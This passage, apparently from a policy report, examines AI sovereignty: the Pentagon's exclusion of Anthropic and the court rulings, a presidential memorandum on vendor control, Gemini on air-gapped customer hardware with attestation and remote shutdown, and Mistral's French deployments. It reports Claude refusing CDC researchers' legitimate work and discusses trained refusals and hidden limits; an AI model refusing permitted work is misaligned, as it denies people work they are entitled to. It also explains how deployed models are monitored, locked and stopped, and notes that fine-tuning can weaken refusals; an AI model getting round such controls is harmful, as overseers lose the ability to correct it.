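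The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed one company's financial loss against court interference in military purchasing during an active conflict, the government technology news site MeriTalk reported. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that, under the 2018 law, Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as having "no reason to doubt" that the company's motives were noble, but motives did not matter under that law.

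Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that, in the court's view, training alone could constrain military operations, even if Anthropic had no access afterwards. The majority therefore did not need to find a kill switch. Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

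Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) identifies two pieces of evidence behind this fear, and both look weak next to the record in California. One was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency, evidently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC staff were using the commercial version of Claude in 2025, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

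The other was a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. According to Steptoe's summary, Anthropic had asserted that an operation would breach its terms. Michael made a milder claim in his statement to the California court, saying that an Anthropic executive had talked to a software supplier and questioned Claude's use in the operation. He did not name any step taken to stop it. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

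Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the 2018 law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

Both rulings still stood in late November 2026. Lin's injunction blocks the designation under the 2010 law and the related orders to other agencies, but the Pentagon can use the 2018 law to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear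 the case, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A victory may come too late to return Claude to the classified networks. Michael said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other systems, MeriTalk reported. The department had set a deadline of 30 September to finish.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case rests on what could happen during an operation. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either prohibition. If he is right, a commander who urgently needed an exception would have to wait for a company's answer. There is also a democratic argument that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but have no say over Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America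 First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a vendor that takes on critical work and then reserves control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes the military decisions. Amodei argued that the developer knows best how its models fail and should therefore be able to rule out uses they are not ready for. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. The call that Michael described would have been needed for only one of the two prohibited uses.

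Even so, two prohibitions can cause more trouble than they seem to, because someone has to interpret them. A drone that picks its own route but needs a person's approval before firing may or may not count as autonomous, and a contract cannot settle every such case in advance. This is the best reason for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms, but a much weaker reason for the designation, since the department could have bought from someone else and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

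Seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, warned the D.C. Circuit in a brief that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation (quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). A vendor that wants Pentagon business now has a reason to leave such safeguards out.

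But a vendor's limits are a weak check if its competitors do not share them, because a surveillance programme that one company refuses to supply can use another's model. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater".

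### What enforces a limit that the vendor cannot monitor

Anthropic had two ways to enforce its prohibitions on a classified network, the contract and the model's training.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy as "purely contractual". Anthropic can enforce the policy only if it learns of a breach, and it has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses Claude. If it did learn of a breach, it could complain, sue, or refuse to supply the next version, but the installed model would keep working in the meantime. Refusing further supply would still give Anthropic some leverage, since the government evidently wanted continued service. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months, and Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out.

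Trained refusals are a poor way to enforce these particular prohibitions, even though they need no monitoring and so seem better suited to a network that the vendor cannot see. A model responds to the text it is given, and a request to match names against phone records may look the same in a lawful investigation of one suspect as in a programme that covers millions of people. The second case is mass surveillance because of its scale and purpose, and neither may be apparent from the text. Refusals also block legitimate work, as the CDC found.

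The Pentagon can also reject a new model whose refusals it dislikes, because it tests every version first. A trained limit would then survive only if the customer agreed to it or failed to notice it, and an unnoticed limit would be the hidden behaviour that Michael warned about. Anthropic therefore cannot enforce its prohibitions against an unwilling customer without doing what it denied it would do.

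That leaves enforcement to the Pentagon itself, which holds the prompts and can keep the risk scores.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, while both lawsuits were under way and a week before the export order. The memorandum sets policy for AI in the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. Fudan University cites a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that links the memorandum's clause on vendor control directly to the dispute with Anthropic.

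The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI from "diverse suppliers", large and small, and lets them customise or build their own systems where commercial products are unsuitable. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. The memorandum sets no minimum number of suppliers and does not require a tested replacement for each critical system, so an agency could comply and still lose an essential service if one vendor left.

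The clause on control is stricter. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to:

- prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on for their missions;
- disable or degrade it;
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

Claude Gov already met the most natural reading of this clause, because Anthropic could do none of these things after delivery. But "prevent use of" could also be read to cover a refusal that the vendor trained into the model, much as the D.C. Circuit majority read "manipulate" in the 2018 law. The clause also accepts a contractual promise, which a vendor can break, in place of technical separation.

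If a company repeatedly acts against these policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows, including its work as a subcontractor. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

The memorandum also forbids unauthorised or unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for compliance. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, which becomes the government's job once the vendor is excluded. It also orders common methods for testing models, again within 120 days.

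Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. It could also change what "all lawful uses" permits, because some of the existing restraint on autonomous weapons comes from a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite itself. Anthropic's prohibition would have stayed in place whatever the new directive allowed.

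Outsiders will find it hard to check how agencies apply these rules. Trump ordered a classified annex for the most sensitive questions, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. An American who suspected that the military was using a model for unlawful surveillance would have to sue under another law, probably without seeing the prompts.

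## Gemini on hardware the customer owns

The Pentagon could shut Anthropic out of Claude Gov because Anthropic did not run the machines. Google sells a related arrangement for Gemini, its family of language models. Customers can run Gemini in their own data centres on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud. The machines and data stay on site, and Google keeps the model's weights secret.

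TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini in 2025 as the first leading closed model that a business could run on its own premises. OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their latest models this way. The US Defense Department has since cleared Gemini Pro and Flash on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud for Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, according to Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. The New Indian Express' *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (2026) reported that Google opened the platform to Indian companies and public bodies in July 2026.

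*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026), written for Google, describes the two versions the company offers. The air-gapped version has no outside connection and runs on hardware that Google supplies. The connected version runs on the customer's own server, and Google manages the software over the internet. The customer therefore has a clearer claim to own the machine in the connected version, but Google can also stop that version more easily. Nearly all the public detail on both versions comes from Google's documentation and contract terms, which describe the intended design and can't replace an outside inspection.

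### How the weights stay hidden from the machine's owner

Whoever controls a server can ordinarily read everything on it. Even if Google encrypts Gemini's weights on the disk, the processor has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator could then copy them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by having the processor encrypt the memory a program uses, with a key that never leaves the chip, so an owner who inspects the memory finds only scrambled data. In the connected version, Google runs Gemini inside a "confidential virtual machine", whose memory is encrypted in this way.

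Google also needs proof that the compartment is genuine and runs the right software. Attestation supplies it, usually in these steps:

1. As the compartment starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software inside.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer built in.
3. A verifier whom the model's owner trusts checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
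4. If both are correct, the verifier releases the key that decrypts the weights. If the customer has altered the software, the fingerprint is different and the weights stay locked.

Google Cloud's *How it works*, the technical guide to the connected version, names Intel's attestation service but does not describe how the keys are sent, so the last step is based on the general method and is not confirmed for Gemini. According to the guide, the customer has to buy a particular Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips and give Google its identification numbers. A Google technician then visits to install the software.

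Suppliers present the protection as mutual. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* describes it as shielding the customer's prompts as well as Google's model. It does shield the prompts from intruders and curious administrators, but Google wrote the program inside the compartment, which has to read every prompt in plain text. A customer with the connected version must trust that program not to send prompts over the permanent internet link. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* promises that all the customer's data stays on its premises, although the machine does report some operating metrics to Google. A customer with the air-gapped version does not need that promise, because the program has no connection to the outside.

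### The limits of hardware protection

Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in confidential computing, and some matter most when the attacker can physically handle the machine. This makes a server hardest to secure when the customer keeps it in its own building. Chip makers repair many of these flaws, but somebody still has to install each repair, which takes longer on a site without a connection. Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is free of faults. Both techniques also depend on the chip makers' keys and designs, so a government that wants to rely less on American companies ends up trusting Intel and Nvidia as well as Google.

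Google seems to rely on contract terms as well as the chips. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require the customer to keep the machines in secured rooms, log access, escort visitors, restrict external drives and track who has custody of the storage. The customer must also tell Google promptly if anyone else gains access to the models. These rules matter beyond Google's business because each new site is another place where someone could steal the weights, and nobody could recall them afterward.

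### One request on an air-gapped site

Suppose an analyst in a defence ministry asks Gemini to summarise field reports. Her software sends the request across the ministry's network to a local API, and the installation checks that she has permission to use the model. A gateway that Google announced in April 2026 can then choose a model and a chip for the job, and records every call. Gemini writes its answer on site. Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview* gives a limit of 32,000 tokens (fragments of words) for the air-gapped models, so she may have to submit a long set of reports in parts.

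The record of her request stays in the building, where nobody at Google's headquarters can read it. But people who work for Google may also be in the building. Under the contract terms, Google provides its generative models on air-gapped sites only as part of a "Google-Operated Solution". The customer gets no licence to the models and may use them only through the API. Somebody acting for Google therefore runs the installation, and whether that person can open the logs depends on the site's access rules. Other companies can do some of this work. In India, the telecoms company Airtel says its own teams manage air-gapped installations of Google's platform, according to TelecomTalk's *Airtel’s Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity*.

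The ministry could learn from the logs if its analyst misused Gemini. But if the ministry itself misused it, the on-site operator would be the only outsider with a chance of noticing, and secrecy rules might stop the operator from telling Google. Google's list of prohibited uses also applies here, and Google can change it at any time, but it cannot see whether a customer complies.

The customer also controls some of the safeguards around the model. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the platform includes tools to detect harmful content. Under the contract, customers who disable or modify safety filters, where the service permits it, are solely responsible for the results. The contract also provides for fine-tuned versions of Google's models. A customer who can fine-tune a model could weaken its refusals without seeing the weights, so sealing the weights protects the refusals only if Google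 also restricts what the customer can train the model to do.

### How a new version arrives

Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how software for the platform as a whole reaches an air-gapped site. Someone with internet access downloads the files from Google, copies them to a portable drive and carries it to the site. Staff there calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if even one character of a file changes, and compare it with the correct value. A match shows that the files are intact, but the check doesn't test how a new model will behave.

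The operators then install the release during a maintenance window that the customer provides. Google Cloud's *Software support and deprecation policy* requires them to apply each new feature or minor version within 60 days, or 120 at the latest, without skipping any. They must apply patches (smaller repairs) "as soon as possible", but may skip some to reach the latest one. The contract sets a 30-day limit for customers that run the platform without Google as the operator. Neither document sets a separate timetable for models.

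A customer can refuse an update by keeping out the drive that carries it or offering no maintenance window, and Google cannot force it remotely. But the customer has no contractual right to keep an old version indefinitely. Google supports each minor version for a year from its release, not from the day the customer installed it, and can ask the customer to upgrade sooner if it cannot fix a serious security flaw in the old version. The customer has a couple of months to test a new version, as the Pentagon did with Claude, but the support policy does not let it reject a release that fails.

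Delay also reduces safety. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 on its own service, so customers had nothing to install. If somebody found a similar fault in Gemini, the air-gapped copies would keep it until someone carried in the repair, and "as soon as possible" is not a fixed deadline. The danger is smaller than on a public service because outsiders cannot send requests to an isolated model, but the ministry's own staff could still exploit the fault.

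Outsiders would also learn little about how these copies perform. The contract lets a customer publish benchmark results only if it includes everything needed to repeat the test and allows Google to benchmark the customer's public products. A defence ministry that used secret prompts to find a fault could hardly meet the first condition.

### Whether Google can stop the model

Google can shut down the connected version remotely. The machine keeps up a "heartbeat", a regular exchange with Google that renews the attestation. If the exchange fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the confidential virtual machines shut down until it resumes. Google Cloud describes this as a security measure, but it also lets Google turn off the model by ending the exchange. An order like the one against Fable 5 could therefore reach a Gemini server in a customer's basement almost as quickly as it reached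 users of an API. A damaged cable would have the same effect, which is awkward for a factory or hospital that bought the server to avoid depending on a distant data centre.

The air-gapped version works without any contact with Google. The contract terms mention neither a remote switch nor a built-in expiry date. That is reasonable evidence that Google cannot stop the model remotely, but it is not proof, because a certificate or licence key could still expire. Attestation does not have to involve a live connection either. Google Cloud says customers can validate one form of it offline, though it describes this for its cloud in general and not for air-gapped Gemini. A buyer that needs certainty should ask Google for a written answer on whether the model can be stopped remotely or expire, then test that answer by running the system in isolation past any renewal date.

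The contract lets Google suspend the models at once if the customer breaks the rules on locked rooms and access, or if Google suspects that the customer is trying to extract parts of a model or build a competing product. When the contract ends, the customer must stop using Google's models and delete them. An operator who works for Google could carry out the suspension or deletion on site, so the requirement that Google operate the system may matter more than any technical lock.

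If the customer sent the operator away, the model would probably keep running for a time, but the customer would be in breach of contract and the machines would go without repairs. A US government order could have a similar result. Google would have to withdraw its people and stop providing updates, leaving the ministry with a working model that its own staff might not know how to maintain.

### Other disconnected offers

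Google plans to give customers more protection against a break with the company through another product, Google Cloud Dedicated, which local partners run. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports that the operator can run the service for up to 12 months without any link to Google and can block updates in an extreme case. Google announced in November 2026 that Gemini would come to this cloud but gave no date. Twelve months would be enough to outlast a dispute like the one in June or to switch suppliers, but not to train a replacement of similar quality.

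Spectro Cloud, which sells a platform for AI agents (models that use other software to carry out tasks), leaves even more to the customer. Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* (2026) describes an early version that runs on standard servers, with or without an internet connection. Each agent works in its own small virtual machine and never holds the passwords it uses. The customer decides which models an agent may reach, keeps a full record of the agent's actions, and can replay them after a fault. Spectro Cloud also offers attestation of the processors and firmware through its partner Fortanix.

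This lets the customer supervise its own system better than a bare model would, but the customer still has to find a model to run on it. The owner of a leading closed model would probably insist on a lock and a contract much like Google's.

### Which motives it satisfies

Google's offer best suits customers that want confidentiality, since an air-gapped site has no outside network connection through which prompts could leave. The legal position is less clear if Google's staff operate the site, because an American court might ask the company for data that those staff can access.

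The air-gapped version also protects a customer from a sudden remote shutdown, but neither version guarantees service after the contract ends. The offer is also unlikely to save money, since Meinhardt and colleagues note that sovereign versions of the big American clouds are more expensive and complicated to run than the ordinary ones.

This arrangement offers less to a government that wants a model to reflect its language and values. If the government fine-tunes one of Google's models, nobody else may use the result, but Google owns the intellectual property and the government must delete the model when the contract ends. Google does not claim ownership of adapters, which are small add-ons that a customer trains on its own data, but an adapter is of little use without the model it was made for.

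The offer does least for industrial policy. Local companies such as Airtel can earn money from running the machines, but the contract forbids customers from using Gemini's output to create or improve similar models. A country that runs Gemini in its own data centre therefore may not use Gemini's answers to train a national model.

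## Mistral's models in the French state

Gemini's customers depend on an American company even when the model runs on their own machines. The French government has tried to avoid this dependence by buying from a domestic supplier, Mistral AI. Arthur Mensch and two colleagues founded the company in April 2023 after working for large American technology firms. It now provides language models to the armed forces and the civil service.

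In May 2026, Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, described the business under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), the official record of the hearing, Mistral had 1,000 employees and a valuation of €12 billion. It gives away the weights of some models and keeps others proprietary. Customers can use an API, or pay a licence fee and have Mistral install its software on their own machines.

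### The armed forces and the civil service

The armed forces ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, had signed a first protocol with Mistral by March 2025, according to the Ministère des Armées. A three-year framework agreement followed in December and became public on 8 January 2026. It lets the armed forces, the ministry's departments and affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission use Mistral's models, software and services. Mistral promised to deploy its products on "France's own infrastructure" (Marchandon, 2026, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*).

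A framework agreement sets the conditions for later orders, so it does not show how many soldiers use the models or for what. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*, which relays the ministry's announcement, gives no price, model version or terms for updates. The article suggests that staff officers could use the models to summarise orders, translate manuals and search maintenance records, but this is the writer's inference. Mistral AI's *Advancing defense research with cutting-edge AI technology* (2026) describes cooperation beyond office work, including joint research with AMIAD on robotics and embedded systems.

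More information is public about the civil service. On 16 June 2026 the government presented "Notre IA" ("our AI"), a plan with €655 million in additional funding, and launched a chatbot called l'Assistant. Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026) reported that about one million of the state's 2.6 million employees would get the chatbot. Carbon (2026) reported in *L’État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents* that about 10,000 employees in six ministries had already tested it for ten months.

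Some terms of the pilot appear in the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), its agreement with DINUM, the state's digital department. DINUM agreed to provide an assistant based on Mistral Medium 3, a proprietary model, or a higher version. The service was to run on dedicated infrastructure at Outscale, a French cloud company. The agreement lets DINUM move everyone to a newer version and does not require it to test that version first or keep the old one available. Mistral did not sign this agreement, and its own contract with the state may contain further conditions.

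The minister's office estimated that the wider rollout, including access to Mistral's models, would cost €700,000, or about 70 cents per employee. Mensch, who has an interest in high forecasts, expects European employers to spend around €10,000 a year per worker on AI within three or four years. The government is evidently planning for much lighter use.

One aim of the Assistant is to stop employees from using consumer chatbots without permission. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2026), David Amiel, the minister for public accounts, warns that employees already use them because they work well, and that the state will fail to stop this unless it offers a good alternative. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that the government has now banned tools like ChatGPT for its staff. If employees comply, fewer confidential files will reach companies that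 have no contract with the state.

But they may not comply if the official tool is poor. Albert, an earlier chatbot that the state built itself, failed in a trial at 48 public service centres. Carbon argues that the Assistant also serves employees badly. Alliancy's *Avec « Notre IA », l’État accélère sa mue souveraine dans l’intelligence artificielle* reports that 80% of the testers wanted more tools of this kind, which suggests demand but is weak evidence of the quality of the Assistant's answers.

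The launch came four days after the American order against Fable 5, and Amiel responded to the order by saying "the best defence is attack". But he had already told the inquiry in May that the rollout would happen during the year, so the order strengthened an existing plan.

### American law and French data

The French government's main legal worry is the CLOUD Act, which the United States adopted in March 2018. It lets American authorities demand data that an American company stores in France, and the company has to comply even if the French government objects. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets the authorities obtain data that American cloud companies hold.

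During an inquiry into public procurement on 10 June 2025, French senators asked Anton Carniaux, legal director of Microsoft's French subsidiary, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's explicit agreement. Carniaux said he could not, PPC Land reported. The question concerned data that Microsoft handled through UGAP, the state's central purchasing body, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. ActuIA quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

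Microsoft also told the senators that it resists unfounded requests and that none had affected a European company in recent years. Its testimony therefore showed that American authorities can obtain French data, but not that they had used this power against the French state. For a ministry with secret files, the power alone may be reason enough to avoid American providers, because the ministry might never find out about a request.

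France's answer is SecNumCloud, a qualification that the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to cloud services. ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, told the National Assembly's inquiry in April 2026 that a service has to meet 1,200 control points (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). Some are technical, while others concern the provider's nationality, share capital and governance. A provider may use foreign technology if the provider is controlled by a European company. Strubel gave the example of S3NS, a cloud built on Google's technology and run by the French defence company Thales.

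Strubel considers this arrangement a solid guarantee against foreign access to data and foreign orders to cut off a service. He said encryption alone does not provide such a guarantee.

SecNumCloud covers the cloud and its operator, and none of the requirements Strubel described concerns how a language model answers. Running a model on a qualified cloud would not stop it from giving dangerous instructions.

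Even a French supplier may be subject to some American law. Mistral sells in the United States, which could give American courts some power over data that Mistral itself controls. Where the model is hosted therefore matters as much as the supplier's nationality. If a ministry's prompts stay on its own machines or on Outscale's, Mistral may not have any data that a court could order it to hand over.

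### The partnership with Germany

France and Germany are extending the same approach across their border. In November 2025 Mistral and SAP, which also sells OpenAI for Germany, announced that SAP would offer Mistral's models on its own platform. SAP (2025) promised a dedicated offer for public services and regulated industries, starting in Germany, and said customers could build applications within their own environments. Ministers from both countries are to chair a steering board. BMDS, the German digital ministry, promised a binding framework agreement by mid-2026.

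For a German ministry, Mistral is still a foreign supplier. Mensch told the French inquiry that export controls on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, apply to Mistral's defence work with France's allies. A German customer that chooses Mistral over an American supplier therefore replaces its dependence on the US government with some dependence on the French government. That is probably a smaller risk, because France and Germany share EU law and a board where they can settle disputes.

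### What remains foreign

Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that Europe obviously cannot compete in AI without relying on suppliers from outside Europe. Chips are the clearest case. Mistral says it trains its newest models in France, on what it calls the country's largest computing cluster, but France does not make graphics processors as advanced as the ones it uses. Anne Le Hénanff, the junior minister for AI, told the inquiry that France would either never be sovereign in microprocessors or become so only after a very long and costly effort. If a foreign government stopped exports, a ministry could keep using the chips it has but could not easily add more or replace broken ones.

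Foreign money also pays for much of the expansion. American venture capital funds own less than 30% of Mistral, and Mensch said he would gladly have taken European investors if there had been any. A share of that size does not by itself give the funds control, though they may have negotiated other rights. Mistral has a very small stake in Campus IA, a large data centre project near Paris that will supply it with computing capacity. One of the deputies said that MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, was contributing €35 billion to the project, whose partners include Nvidia.

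Strubel told the Assemblée nationale that nobody has a solution to a general cut-off from American or Chinese technology, and that the situation would quickly become untenable if Europe stopped receiving software updates. A French model would help little if the operating systems and network equipment around it stopped getting security updates.

### If Mistral failed, changed its terms or was sold

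If Mistral went bankrupt, copies on the armed forces' own machines could probably keep running, but nobody at Mistral would repair faults or train a successor. France could also keep and adapt the models whose weights Mistral has already published. The Assistant uses a proprietary model, so its future would depend on whether the state's contract lets DINUM or Outscale keep running the weights. The economy ministry's agreement does not deal with this.

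The Assistant's design would make a price rise or a new restriction easier to survive. The state controls the chat service that employees see and can connect a different model behind it. According to Alliancy, Amiel calls this a "multi-socket" that avoids dependence on any one model or supplier. He told the inquiry that sovereignty means protection from sudden price rises as well as from foreign law and kill switches. The ability to switch models is the most useful protection France has, provided that DINUM has tested a replacement before it needs one. Alliancy does not mention a second model already in use.

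The state also has some bargaining power, because French public bodies account for about 10% of Mistral's software revenue, by Mensch's estimate. But it is less able to build a replacement itself. A February 2026 circular from the prime minister tells ministries to share existing tools first, buy second and build only as a last resort. Amiel plans to bring several hundred digital jobs back into the civil service from 2027, which would at least give the state more people who can run and compare models.

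A sale to an American company would matter most. Mensch said Mistral refuses offers and intends to list on the stock market eventually. The government can also block some foreign takeovers. ANSSI reviews every foreign investment in French cybersecurity companies, and looks especially closely at firms that supply critical state functions. It sometimes objects, but it can only warn about investments below the legal thresholds.

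If a sale went through, the CLOUD Act would apply to any data Mistral held. The US government could also order the new owner to stop supplying foreign customers, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June. The models already on French machines would keep working, which would give the state time to find another supplier.

### Who sets the limits and who checks them

Mistral does not ask for the kind of limits Anthropic wanted to keep in its Pentagon contract. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that his company, unlike others, claims no say over how the armed forces use its products. He said Mistral explains how reliable a tool is and the army decides how to use it, because the army has a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks. He also called AI in autonomous systems indispensable for deterring countries such as Russia.

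This is a good argument about who should decide, but it also requires that someone can check the decisions. If the models run on isolated military systems, Mistral cannot notice an unlawful use, and it claims no right to object to a lawful but reckless one. The remaining checks are the armed forces' own controls and oversight by parliament and the courts, but parliament and the courts may never see the prompts.

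Mensch told deputies that Mistral's models can find all the software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos has been publicly credited with finding. He gave no test results, and he was talking about a competitor's product. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 because of its ability to find such flaws. If Mensch is right, French ministries can run models with the same ability without any outside company watching for misuse.

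The published agreement for the Assistant's pilot does little to fill this gap. The Ministère de l'économie and DINUM agreed to record how employees used the tool and what they needed, so that the state could make better purchases. They set no safety tests for new models and no rules on how long to keep prompts, and they gave no outside body a right of inspection. Mensch said that Mistral has a security and safety team and gives customers tools to check that their applications behave as intended, but it is up to the state to run those checks.

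Employees may also gain some say. Amiel's office hoped to reach an agreement with the civil service unions by autumn 2026. One union, Unsa, wants the agreement to guarantee that people take precedence over AI throughout the process, and another, the CGT, wants the government to rule out job cuts.

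## Companies that run language models in-house

Mistral sells models that companies can run on their own machines, an arrangement it also offers the French armed forces. In December 2025 it announced such a deal with HSBC, a London bank. Companies usually decide whether to run models this way based on confidentiality, cost and the quality of the models they can run.

### HSBC's agreement with Mistral

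HSBC gets access to Mistral's commercial models for several years, including future ones, and works with Mistral's engineers to build applications. The models run on the bank's internal systems and support a platform its staff use worldwide. They help analyse the long documents behind loans, translate information, write to clients and look for savings in procurement. HSBC wants to extend this to customer-facing work such as making credit decisions, checking new customers, and detecting fraud and money laundering. It was already running hundreds of AI applications, according to Business Recorder's *HSBC taps French start-up Mistral to supercharge generative-AI rollout* (2025).

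HSBC presents the deal mainly as a way to save its employees time. Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, makes the case for control, promising the bank "full ownership of data". That control seems to matter for the planned uses because a loan file can contain a client's accounts and unpublished plans, and the rules on sharing it differ between the countries where HSBC operates. If the file never leaves the bank's systems, HSBC does not have to justify sending it to an AI company.

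Access to future models protects HSBC from being stuck with an ageing one, and the bank says it continually assesses models from other developers. HSBC has not published the price, the number of users or what happens to the installed models when the agreement ends. If the installation sends no prompts back to Mistral, only HSBC can detect an employee using a model to prepare a fraud.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

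A lawsuit in New York showed companies how a provider can lose control over what it stores. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted users' conversations with ChatGPT as evidence. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not say whether it would. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

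According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company had to keep data from the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and from ordinary API customers, although it normally removes deleted chats and API records within 30 days. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI stores no prompts or answers. At a hearing on 27 May, two weeks after her order, Wang confirmed that it excluded Enterprise.

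OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to reconsider the order, but he left it in place on 26 June. Stein found it reasonable to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats as of 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to continue preserving chats from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named. OpenAI says only a small legal and security team can open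 the stored data.

The publishers also obtained chats that OpenAI had stored routinely. In January 2026, Stein confirmed that OpenAI must give them 20 million anonymised logs (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). The sample excluded Enterprise, Edu, Business and API customers (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The court was still issuing orders in the case in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

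The order mainly affected smaller firms that used the Team plan or the API on standard terms. Large companies could avoid it with an Enterprise or zero-retention contract, so the episode gives them a weaker reason to self-host. But a provider may not offer zero retention for its most capable models, as Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Fable 5 showed.

A court can still order a company that hosts its own model to preserve and produce its logs, including prompts, if they matter to a case. The advantage of self-hosting is that the company holds these records, so a dispute between its AI provider and a newspaper is unlikely to involve them.

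### When self-hosting is cheaper

An API customer pays for each token, so the monthly cost is V × p, where V is the number of tokens in millions and p is the price per million. A company that buys its own machine pays almost the same amount however much it uses it:

F = H/L + E + S

H is the price of the hardware, L the number of months the company expects to use it, E the monthly electricity bill and S the monthly cost of staff. The two options cost the same at the volume V* = F/p. V* also has to be below the number of tokens the machine can produce.

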